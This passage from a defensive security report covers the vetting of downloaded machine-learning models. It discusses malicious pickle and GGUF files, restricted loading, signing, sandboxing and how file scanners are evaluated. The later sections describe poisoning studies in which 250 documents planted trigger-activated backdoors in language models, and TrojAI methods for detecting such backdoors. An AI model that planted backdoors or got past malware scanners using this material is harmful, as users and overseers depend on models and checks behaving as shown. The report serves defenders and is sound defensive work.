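An organisation that checks thousands of models will probably run a static scanner on all of them and a dynamic scanner only on those still in doubt. This saves computing time, but the dynamic scanner will never check a malicious model that the static scanner passed. An organisation with only a few high-stakes models, such as those used in vehicles, can justify running both scanners on every model.

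### Loading a pickle file with fewer permissions

Scanning depends on recognising an attack. The alternative is to limit what any file can do when it loads.

PyTorch's weights-only loading is the most widely available control of this kind. It keeps the Pickle Machine but lets it import only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. It would have stopped part of the November attack that JFrog reported. The fake language model contained two malicious pickle files, and ThreatRoundup says this default blocks both.

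Weights-only loading is incompatible with some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that weights-only loading forbids. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Many of the forbidden functions came from major libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers.

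A user can add functions to PyTorch's list but has to judge alone whether they are safe. Some libraries avoid this problem by switching the protection off. Flair does this for its models, so a user who relies on PyTorch's default would lose the protection without changing anything. An organisation should therefore check the setting in the library that loads its model, not just which version of PyTorch is installed.

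Weights-only loading has also had flaws. The sample report in Chhabria's article warns of a critical one and recommends PyTorch 2.6.1 or later. Pradhan and colleagues have since reported another attack that bypasses the restriction. Weights-only loading is still well worth using, but it should not be the only barrier against an untrusted file.

PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, addresses the compatibility problem by writing a separate policy for each library. A harmless model needs only the functions that rebuild its own parts, and those parts appear in the library's source code, which the user already trusts. PickleBall can work out the policy from that code before anyone opens the untrusted file.

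Suppose a library defines a class called RoadSignDetector. PickleBall puts this class in a queue and applies one of two rules:

- If the class has its own method for rebuilding itself, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function that the method names. It then adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the file to import the class but not to call it as a function. It then adds the class's subclasses and the types of all its attributes to the queue.

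The detector's attributes might include layers, which would contain arrays of weights, so the analysis works down through the model. It examines each class once and stops when no classes are left in the queue. It produces a list of permitted imports and a shorter list of permitted calls. Keeping the lists separate matters because most attacks do their damage by calling a function.

When the model loads, PickleBall replaces Python's own pickle software and enforces the two lists. If the file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder that raises an error only if something tries to use it. Python lets programs add attributes while they run, so reading the source code can miss a few legitimate parts. With placeholders, a harmless model can still work if it never uses the missing part.

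In the researchers' tests this added about 2.6% to loading time. PickleBall stopped every malicious file but loaded only about four in five of the harmless ones. It also needed some manual preparation, such as small edits to a library's source code before the analysis could read it. Ohayon and colleagues consider the setup too complex to scale. An organisation that uses three or four model libraries could probably manage the work, but a public platform that accepts models from any library would find it much harder.

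Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack. They also do not address attacks on the model's weights, so a backdoored road-sign model would satisfy the policy and load normally.

### Storing the weights without code

The Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this problem because its files have no instruction for importing or calling a function. Each file holds the weights and a short header that describes them, and a program can load it with very few operations. Kellas and colleagues describe the format as secure and cite independent audits.

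The program that loads a model's weights also needs the model's structure, which has to come from outside the weights file. Taking it from an established library is fairly safe, but if it comes from a script in the same repository, the user is again running a stranger's code. The file's header can also hold suspicious content, and Promptfoo's scanner checks it.

Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from popular repositories that do this. A program may therefore load the pickle version even when a safetensors file is present, so the safest course is to delete the pickle version from the local copy.

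Pickle also remains widely used. In March 2025 about 45% of the popular repositories contained pickle files. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. They attribute this to convenience, since a pickle file can store a model's structure and weights together.

An organisation can convert a pickle model to safetensors itself. This normally requires loading the pickle file first, so it should be done in a sandbox. Conversion removes code from the stored model but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them remains.

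### Other formats and the files beside the weights

Pickle gets most of the attention because attackers use it most. Ohayon and colleagues cite a count in which 95% of the malicious models on Hugging Face were pickle-based. Other formats also have features that an attacker could misuse, and Promptfoo's documentation sets out what a scanner should look for in each:

| Format | What needs checking |
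|---|---|
| Keras | Layers that contain Python code |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operations that read or write files or run Python |
| TensorFlow Lite | Custom operations, and access to the full set of TensorFlow operations |
| ONNX | Custom operations, and references to files outside the model |
| GGUF | Chat templates and other descriptive data |
| ZIP and TAR archives | Every file inside, and paths that would overwrite system files |

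This list comes from a company that sells scanning, and the fact that a feature could carry an attack doesn't show that attackers use it. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no real attacks through TensorFlow SavedModel or ONNX. The malicious GGUF files of November 2026 show that attackers can eventually exploit such gaps.

Few free scanners cover these formats. Chhabria compared four of them in March 2026 and found that picklescan handled about four kinds of format, Fickling two, ModelScan about eight and Promptfoo's ModelAudit more than 42. Only ModelAudit could read TensorFlow Lite, ONNX, GGUF or safetensors. The comparison favours the company that published it, but anyone can check it against the tools' documentation. If picklescan gives no warning about a road-sign model in TensorFlow Lite, the file could still be unsafe, because picklescan did not examine it.

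Restricted loading also has limits with GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. Düzgün (2026) reported the five malicious models for the research group malspark in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. Loading the files did no damage by itself, so a dynamic scanner that watched only the loading stage would have detected nothing.

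Malspark found the models by reading their chat templates as text. Its free tool, gguf-radar, checks the template and looks for data after the end of the weights. It can then build a clean file with identical weights. A user can also ignore the template in the file and supply a reviewed one.

Code in separate scripts needs its own check. On Hugging Face, a model's settings file can direct the loading software to Python files in the same repository. Well-designed libraries run those files only if the user explicitly allows it. Weights-only loading could not have protected users who gave this permission from the fake language model that JFrog reported.

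An organisation should refuse this permission by default and make an exception only after someone has read the scripts. Some scanners can help. MalHug, a research tool, extracts code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, then traces how suspicious data moves through it. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. But a scanner that reads scripts cannot check a command that a script fetches later from an outside website, as the fake Privacy Filter's script did.

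### What a signature proves

A digital signature is harder to fake than a plain checksum. The publisher calculates a checksum of the model files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed exactly those files.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each change they make to a repository, but says that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. An impostor can sign with their own key, so the recipient needs to know in advance whose signature to expect.

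The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has developed a tool for signing models. The tool calculates a checksum for each file in the model's folder and signs a list of the checksums. The recipient's software recalculates the checksums and compares them with the signed list. Because the signature covers settings and scripts as well as weights, verification would fail if someone changed the chat template.

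Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. The log helps a publisher notice a signature that someone else made in its name, but it does not prevent an attacker who controls the publisher's account from making one.

Signing protects a model between the publisher and the user. It would reveal that someone had replaced the road-sign model in a company's registry, as long as the signing key was stored elsewhere. Like a checksum, it cannot detect problems that arose before the model was signed, so a valid signature does not show that the training data were clean.

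### Isolating the first load

A sandbox limits the damage if every earlier check has missed a malicious file. A container, which separates a program from others on the same computer, is quick to set up but shares the host's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system and gives stronger separation. In either case, the model should have no administrator rights and no way to reach passwords, access keys or other files.

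The malware in JFrog's November case shows why the last condition matters. It searched for passwords and keys in the settings of the running system, including those that connect one service to another. Its first victim was the AI agent that had built the model. The agent tested the model without adequate isolation, so the malware collected the agent's keys and posted them online.

The stolen data went to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company that allowed its servers to contact only Hugging Face would not have blocked the transfer. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. Cutting off the network entirely during the first load is safer still, and practical if the organisation has already stored a complete copy of the model.

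A sandbox would contain a program that started inside it, but it cannot make the model's answers trustworthy. A person could still copy a malicious command from the model's reply and run it on another computer. The protection also ends when someone moves the model out of the sandbox. Code set to activate only on a particular date or computer could then run with whatever access the new environment provides.

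### What Hugging Face's verdicts mean

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Pradhan and colleagues list five scanners:

- ClamAV is a free antivirus program that Cisco maintains. Hugging Face's older documentation warns that it does not cover pickle attacks. Cisco has since released ClamAV 1.5, which recognises AI model files.
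- Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones.
- Guardian is Protect AI's commercial scanner, and it looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI says that it scans the files in public repositories.
- JFrog's scanner checks whether any code it finds is malicious.
- VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October of that year that its results would appear beside files on Hugging Face.

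The five results are not fully independent, because VirusTotal was also adding picklescan and Protect AI's free ModelScan to its own service. If one of those scanners missed a threat, several of the results could wrongly show the file as clean.

The platform shows the scan results and largely leaves the decision to the user. If one file in a repository is unsafe, a warning appears for the whole repository. A missing badge is easy to misread because, according to Hugging Face, the scan may not have started, may still be running or may have ended in an error. A procedure that fails closed treats a file without a badge as unchecked.

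JFrog says that some models with Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label are harmless and that some malicious models lack the label. Hugging Face describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort and makes users responsible for the final check.

Scanners also differ in what they warn about. Chhabria describes a Tagalog language model for which VirusTotal, JFrog and Protect AI reported no issue, ClamAV reported a suspicious file and ModelAudit reported a critical problem. Chhabria counts this as a malicious file that the others missed. But the article identifies only a risky way of loading the model and no harmful action, so the others may have been right. A user who sees conflicting results should check which function triggered the warning and whether the model's library needs it.

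### Recording the result

A useful record contains the checksum of every file, the repository and version it came from, and the signer's identity if the model was signed. It lists each scanner, its version and any files it skipped. It also notes how the organisation loaded the model and who approved any exception.

These details let the organisation act when someone discovers an attack later. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that malspark reported, but an identical copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another source of models for personal computers. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) showed this by comparing checksums, without downloading the model. A company with good records could search its own storage in the same way, instead of relying on file names, which an employee may have changed.

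McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, advises scanning every model again just before deployment in case someone has changed it in storage. Comparing the file's checksum with the recorded one is a faster way to detect a change. A new scan is still worthwhile if new rules have been added to the scanner since the last one, because an unchanged file that passed before may now fail.

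## Measuring how well file scanners work

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, compared three free scanners: ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling. The researchers built all 170 test files themselves, so they knew which ones were malicious. They grouped the files into 145 families so that a file and its renamed copies would count only once. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were deliberately damaged files that the researchers left unlabelled. The scanners' accuracy could therefore be measured on 135 families.

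A scanner could also reach no verdict. Most tests leave out such cases, but Lan and colleagues counted them and found that they changed the results more than the scanners' mistakes did.

### Files without a verdict

The decision rate is the share of items on which a tool reaches any verdict. Among the 135 labelled families it ranged from half to all:

| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
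| Decision rate | 67 of 135 (49.6%) | 135 of 135 (100%) | 110 of 135 (81.5%) |
| Malicious families flagged | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious families cleared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious families undecided | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless families flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless families cleared | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless families undecided | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Median time per file | 14.3 seconds | 0.96 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

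ModelScan made no errors in the 67 families it classified. Its maker could truthfully advertise 100% precision and 100% recall from this test, but those figures would exclude the 68 families it did not classify, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones.

Slow scanning explains few of these gaps. The researchers allowed ModelScan 60 seconds per file, and 95% of its runs ended within about 16 seconds, so few, if any, can have timed out. The 25 families that Fickling left undecided were in formats outside its stated coverage.

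A system that fails open lets an undecided file through, while one that fails closed holds it back. The same test results then lead to quite different protection:

| | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Stops 22 of 70 malicious families (31%) and no harmless ones | Stops all 70, and holds 20 of 65 harmless ones (31%) |
| ModelAudit | Stops all 70, and holds 60 of 65 harmless ones (92%) | The same, since it decided every family |
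| Fickling | Stops 60 of 70 (86%), and holds 50 of 65 harmless ones (77%) | Stops all 70, and holds all 65 harmless ones |

ModelScan did best on these files when it failed closed, blocking any file it could not finish scanning. Both it and ModelAudit stopped all 70 malicious families, but ModelScan held only a third as many harmless ones. The 70 of 70 result does not measure ModelScan's recall, though, since it stopped 48 of those families only because its scans did not finish. A malicious file that it could finish reading might well pass.

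Failing closed also leaves someone to sort out the 68 families that ModelScan left undecided. Passing them to a second scanner, ModelAudit, would not have released any files, because it flagged all 20 harmless families as well as all 48 malicious ones. Its findings would still have given a reviewer some reasons for concern.

Running all three scanners on every file, and blocking any file that at least one of them flagged, would have been worse. It would have stopped all 70 malicious families but also blocked 60 harmless ones, the same result as using ModelAudit alone. Fickling detected no malicious family that the other two missed.

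Nearly all the false alarms were warnings that a file used custom Python objects, which can run code during loading. The warnings were accurate, but the files did nothing harmful, so Lan and colleagues counted them as false positives. An organisation that refuses all such files would not consider these warnings mistakes, but one that needs models with custom parts would find them close to useless. This is especially true of Fickling's warnings, because Fickling flagged every labelled family on which it reached a verdict.

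The test was limited to synthetic files in pickle or PyTorch formats. Malicious families made up 52% of the labelled families, far more than any real collection would contain. The researchers found that misleading file names changed no verdicts in 15 comparisons, but they did not test disguised contents.

### What an F1 score leaves out

Researchers often combine precision and recall in one number, the F1 score:

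F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. A scanner with 90% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of only 18%. F1 equals twice the number of malicious files detected, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The formula excludes undecided files and harmless files that the scanner correctly cleared.

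In the eBay test, ModelAudit had a precision of 54% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 70%. A program that flagged every labelled family would have had an F1 of 68%. ModelScan's F1 was 100% on the families it decided, but it drops to 48% if its 48 undecided malicious families count as misses.

F1 is also the main result reported for SafePickle, the tool that classifies pickle files by their mix of instructions. Ohayon and colleagues tested it on their collection of 727 files, 79 of which were malicious. Their abstract reports an F1 of 90% for SafePickle and between 7% and 63% for ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal.

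SafePickle's score is calculated differently from those of the existing scanners. Its detection rates match a test on about a fifth of the files, roughly 16 malicious and 130 harmless. It detected 14 of the 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of the 130 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 82%. To get the published 90%, one has to average this with the F1 for recognising harmless files, which is 98%. The existing scanners' scores cover only the detection of malicious files. Calculated the same way, SafePickle still leads by 82% to 63%, but one more missed malicious file would have lowered its score to 79%.

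Fickling's 63% appears to cover only some of the 727 files. Its published rates and F1 score are consistent with each other only if they were calculated from 77 or 154 files. Fickling apparently reached no verdict on the rest, and the comparison doesn't show this low decision rate. VirusTotal's 14% doesn't measure how well its engines detect malicious files, because the researchers sent it only each file's checksum and asked whether any engine had flagged that file before. A malicious file that nobody had submitted would have counted as clean.

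A second comparison used files that other researchers had collected to test PickleBall, the tool that writes a loading policy for each library. SafePickle, trained on its own collection, reached a reported 81% on these files. The abstract sets this against 76% for PickleBall. It does not mention picklescan, which scored 87% in the same table:

| Tested on the PickleBall files | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported F1 |
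|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle, trained on its own collection | 93% | 39% | 81% |
| SafePickle, trained on PickleBall files | 86% | 4% | 91% |
| Picklescan | 97% | 7% | 87% |
| PickleBall | 100% | 20% | 76% |

So picklescan beat SafePickle unless SafePickle had first been trained on the same collection. A buyer's situation is closer to the first row, because the files that matter most come from strangers. The 81% F1 score is also hard to reproduce. The researchers report that this collection has 82 malicious and 255 harmless files. With those numbers, a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 39% give an F1 of about 59%. Averaging over both classes raises it only to about 67%.

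SafePickle caught all nine evasive files that the team rebuilt from another group's research, so its idea may still be good. But a tool that flags 39% of unfamiliar harmless files will also flag some unfamiliar malicious ones by chance.

### One scanner, very different results

Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, tested it on safe files from Hugging Face and on malicious files made by adding attack code to safe ones. Fickling caught all the malicious files and cleared 99% of the safe ones. In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues ran it on 3,000 safe models from Hugging Face, and it flagged 2,834 (94%).

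Ohayon and colleagues' two results fall in between, while the eBay test produced a rate of 100%. The other free scanners vary just as widely. These are the false-positive rates from five tests:

| Harmless files tested | Fickling | Picklescan | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, files from Hugging Face | 1% | – | – |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | 43% | 7% | 100% |
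| Pradhan and colleagues, popular text models | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Lan and colleagues, synthetic files | 100% | – | 0% |

(Some of these rates leave out files on which the scanner reached no verdict.)

Different settings probably explain most of the gap for Fickling. PyPI's *Fickling*, the tool's page on Python's public package index, describes two modes. One is meant for machine learning and only compares a file's imports with an allowlist. The other searches more generally for malicious content and also treats oddities such as an unused value as suspicious. Trail of Bits tested the allowlist, while Pradhan and colleagues used the general search.

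A further experiment by Pradhan and colleagues supports this explanation. PyTorch's weights-only loading permits all 15 of the libraries that Fickling flagged most often in harmless models. When the researchers added PyTorch's list of permitted libraries to Fickling's, the number of models rated "likely unsafe" fell from 2,834 to 4. Another 2,370 models still received the milder rating "suspicious" because they failed a different check. Fickling's false-positive rate was then 79% if both ratings count as alarms, or 0.1% if only "likely unsafe" does.

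The samples explain much less, since both teams used ordinary models from Hugging Face. Neither team compared the two modes on the same files, so the explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A buyer who reads the 99% figure and then runs the general check will get very different results from those Trail of Bits describes.

Picklescan's results depend more on how the researchers chose their files. Pradhan and colleagues took the most-liked text models and left out any that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Those scanners include picklescan, so it was unlikely to raise a false alarm. The filter probably helped ModelScan too, because Hugging Face also runs a commercial scanner from the same maker.

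ModelScan flagged every harmless file in one study and none in the other. Ohayon and colleagues and Pradhan and colleagues used the same version of its code, so the software can't explain the difference. The filter may account for part of it, and so may the way each team turned ModelScan's output into a verdict. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as malicious if ModelScan reported any issue.

Testers also choose how to count crashes, and readers rarely see that choice. Fickling crashed on 24 of the 3,000 harmless models, and Pradhan and colleagues counted those as correctly cleared. This makes little difference here, but the same rule would make a scanner that often crashes look more accurate than it is.

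### When the maker runs the comparison

*ModelAudit vs ModelScan* reports a test in which ModelAudit found 16 security issues and ModelScan found 3. Webster, who wrote the comparison, co-founded Promptfoo, which makes ModelAudit. The test used 11 files: five pickle files, three configuration files, two archives and one file in PMML, a format for describing statistical models.

ModelScan could not analyse five of the 11 files, including all three configuration files. This difference in coverage matters to an organisation that needs those file types checked, but it is weak evidence of which tool is better at detecting malicious code in files that both can read.

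The number of issues reported is even less informative, because scanners can count the same threat differently. For one malicious pickle file, ModelScan reported one issue, the dangerous function, while ModelAudit reported two, the function and the instruction that called it. Counting flagged files instead of issues narrows the gap between ModelAudit and ModelScan from 16 issues against 3 to 8 files against 3.

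Only one of the 11 files was a harmless model, so the test could not show how often either tool raises false alarms. Promptfoo published the files and scripts, which lets anyone repeat the comparison, and Webster advises teams to try both tools on their own models.

Chhabria also reports that Promptfoo found no false alarms from ModelAudit in a final run on 100 models or in a later check of more than 200. Yet ModelAudit flagged 60 of 65 harmless families in the eBay test. Both results can be correct, because the two tests used different kinds of files. Before the final run, Promptfoo had repeatedly scanned real models from Hugging Face and corrected the tool whenever it flagged a legitimate one, so the run measured performance on the kind of model the engineers had just tuned it for. The eBay researchers gave their harmless files custom objects that are likely to trigger false alarms.

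An organisation that downloads only popular models should expect a result closer to Promptfoo's. The eBay result is a more relevant warning for an organisation whose own engineers build unusual models.

### Known malware and new attacks

Recall varies as much as the false-positive rate, and it depends mainly on whether the scanner's makers could have seen the attack before. The best evidence on real malware comes from the 91 malicious models that MalHug found on Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool ran for more than three months on a copy of the platform at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Of the 91, 76 used pickle-based formats and 15 used Keras.

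Pradhan and colleagues later ran other tools on 85 of these models. Picklescan and ModelScan each detected 84, and Fickling and PyTorch's weights-only loading stopped all 85. ModelTracer, which watches a model while it loads, detected only 63.

The test favoured the static scanners, which may partly explain their excellent results. MalHug uses Fickling and ModelScan in its first stage to pick out suspicious models, so malware that both tools miss would probably never have entered the collection. The models had also been public for some time, so the scanners' makers could have updated them to detect any they had missed.

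Pradhan and colleagues designed new attacks to evade scanners. The attacks got past picklescan and ModelScan in all 3,000 test files, and past JFrog's and Protect AI's commercial scanners in the few files uploaded to Hugging Face.

A scanner's recall therefore means very little without a description of the malicious files used in the test. A scanner that catches 99% of known malware is useful because attackers reuse old code. For example, one account had uploaded ten of the models that MalHug found. But an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack to evade it, can run a free scanner on their own computer and revise a file until it passes.

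Test results also go out of date. Chhabria counts more than 60 published security advisories for picklescan and 12 for Fickling. The maintainers fixed the weaknesses that Promptfoo reported, so a result from an older version may understate how well the current version detects known attacks, and it doesn't show how well the scanner would detect new ones.

### When almost every file is harmless

The malicious share in these tests ranged from 11% in Ohayon and colleagues' collection to about half in the eBay test. By comparison, MalHug's 91 detections equal about 0.012% of the 760,999 models Hugging Face listed in July 2024.

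Suppose a scanner with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checks 100,000 files, 12 of which are malicious. It flags about 11 of the malicious files and probably misses one. It also flags 1% of the 99,988 harmless files, or about 1,000, so only about one alert in 94 points to a malicious file. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

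The general formula for precision is:

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of files that are malicious, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would add about one true alert to the 11, while a lower false-positive rate would remove hundreds of false ones:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
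|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 11 | 6,999 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 11 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 10 | 52% |

The first row uses picklescan's false-positive rate on the PickleBall files, which is one of its better results. For half the alerts to be true, a scanner can wrongly flag at most about one harmless file in 9,000. None of the tests above, including the one with 3,000 harmless files, had enough of them to demonstrate a rate that low.

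F1 changes just as sharply. The scanner with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 94% on a test set that is half malicious, but 2% on the 100,000 files. An F1 score from a balanced test therefore doesn't indicate how many false alarms the scanner will raise in daily use.

MalHug's records show the same effect on real files. Its first filter found 4,639 uses of risky functions in models and dataset-loading scripts. About 91% of them were `getattr`, and the researchers found none of those to be malicious. After the later stages and a manual review, 91 models and 9 scripts remained.

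The figure of 12 in 100,000 is a lower bound for several reasons:

- MalHug could not open models with restricted access, so it analysed 705,991 of the 760,999. Of those, 133,058 contained no model at all. Among the repositories with something to scan, the rate was about 16 in 100,000.
- It detects only what its rules describe, and nobody knows how many malicious models it missed.
- It treated some formats as safe, including GGUF, which attackers used in November 2026.
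- Models that Hugging Face had already removed were no longer there to find.

However, some of the 91 were demonstrations by security researchers that did no direct harm, so the number of real attacks was smaller. Zhao and colleagues saw malicious uploads increase towards the end of the period they studied, so a figure from 2024 is a rough guide at best.

An organisation's own rate will differ too. For a company that downloads only from a few well-known publishers, the rate of malicious files is probably far below 12 in 100,000. A military supplier that an opponent has singled out may receive just one malicious file, built specifically to attack it, and the public average doesn't help estimate that risk.

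Scanning can still be useful when precision is low. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an organisation that adopts 20 models a year would expect about one false alarm every five years, and could investigate it thoroughly. Most buyers scan a number of models much closer to this than to a public platform's, and for them missed attacks and undecided files deserve more attention than precision.

### Scanners and formats without independent results

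Nearly all of this evidence is about free scanners. Lan and colleagues left out commercial products, and Ohayon and colleagues included VirusTotal's commercial engines only through the checksum lookup. None of these studies tested HiddenLayer's scanner.

Pradhan and colleagues came closest to measuring how well commercial scanners work, by testing the ones that Hugging Face runs on its platform. They tested only a few files, because uploading thousands of malicious models would have endangered other users and could have led to a ban. All the files were malicious and built to evade detection, so the results show that the scanners can be evaded but don't provide a false-positive rate or an estimate of recall on ordinary malware.

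Results for a free tool do not carry over to a paid one from the same company. Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, covers more than 35 formats, according to Chhabria, while its free ModelScan covers about eight. Guardian may classify many of the files that ModelScan left undecided, but nobody outside the company has published results showing whether it does.

There is also little evidence for formats other than pickle. eBay, Ohayon and colleagues, and Pradhan and colleagues all used pickle-based files in their accuracy tests. For a buyer with a road-sign model in TensorFlow Lite, none of these tests provides an independent measurement of any scanner's recall on that format.

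A vendor can fill much of this gap by reporting its results as in the eBay table, with counts of the malicious and harmless files its product flagged, cleared and left undecided, along with the version, the settings and the origin of the files. These six counts are enough to calculate recall, the false-positive rate, the decision rate and the effect of failing open or closed. If a vendor offers only an F1 score or a detection percentage, the buyer should ask for the counts behind it.

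## Looking for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison language models of every size tested. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The researchers behind the paper came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

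The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, normally about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document had a passage of ordinary writing, then the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

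The researchers then compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

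The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. The results show that a huge dataset won't reliably dilute a small amount of poison, but they don't establish 250 documents as a general safety threshold.

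### Checking the data before training

An organisation that trains its own model can check the data for poison before training. The simplest safeguard is provenance, a record of where each part of the data came from, who labelled it and who changed it. Provenance does not reveal poison by itself, but if someone discovers that an attacker has compromised a supplier, engineers can use the record to remove that supplier's photographs and retrain the road-sign model on the rest.

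Access control doesn't stop poisoned data from an outside contractor, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate one. A second person can recheck some of the contractor's labels, but a random sample easily misses rare poison. Suppose 50 of 10,000 photographs show a stop sign with a yellow square but are labeled "speed limit". Someone who rechecks 200 photographs at random has about a 36% chance of missing all 50.

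Checksums protect data between collection and training. If the person who compiles a list of web addresses also records a checksum for each picture, a picture that an attacker substitutes later will not match. Harmless changes such as resizing also break the match, so this check rejects some good pictures. As with model files, a checksum can't reveal tampering that happened before it was recorded.

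Outlier filtering looks for examples that differ from others with the same label. A simple version for the road-sign photographs has four steps:

1. Pass each photograph through a trained image model and save the numbers that one of its later layers produces. These numbers summarise what the photograph shows.
2. Group the photographs by label.
3. Calculate the average summary for each group.
4. Review or discard the photographs that are farthest from their group's average.

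Stop signs mislabelled as "speed limit" should stand out because their summaries resemble those of other stop signs. The method needs the training data and a trustworthy model to produce the summaries. Its error rates depend on the attack and the cut-off the engineers choose, so the rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Attackers can also make poisoned data that is hard to detect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an image attack in which no single training example looks suspicious. It also cites a study of preference data, the human judgements that developers use to make a language model more helpful. Poisoning 0.5% of that data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly filters failed to prevent it.

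Even a fairly good filter may only force the attacker to plant more documents. If a filter removed 60% of poisoned documents, an attacker who had planted 250 would have 100 left, which was too few to work in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But the attacker could plant 625 and still have 250 left.

False alarms matter less in screening training data than in file scanning, because engineers can discard suspicious text without reviewing it. A language model trained without 1% of its clean text would probably perform about as well. False alarms could do more harm to a road-sign model, because its rarest useful photographs, such as those of signs covered in snow, also look like outliers.

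### What the TrojAI programme found

Most buyers cannot make any of these checks because they never see the training data for the models they download. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors, therefore concentrated on finished models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020.

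TrojAI ran as a series of contests. Test teams, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. The contests began with image classifiers and later covered object detection, language tasks, models that learn by trial and error, and models that recognise malicious PDF files or network traffic. They added large language models in 2024, after Meta released models whose weights researchers could inspect.

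Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar ones. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

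Detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of model to another, such as from image recognition to language. A buyer with a road-sign model should therefore look for results on image classification and object detection and give little weight to a vendor's success with language models.

The final report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Less than two weeks after the report's date, Microsoft published a scanner that found most of the backdoors in a test on language models. This result weakens the report's pessimistic view but doesn't refute it, because the test covered only a narrow kind of backdoor.

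### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, an influential trigger inversion method from 2019, checks each label of an image classifier for a backdoor. On a road-sign classifier, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify any sign as a speed limit, then repeats the search for "stop", "yield" and the other labels. If one label needs only a small patch while the others need large changes, that label probably has a backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean photographs, but not the original training data.

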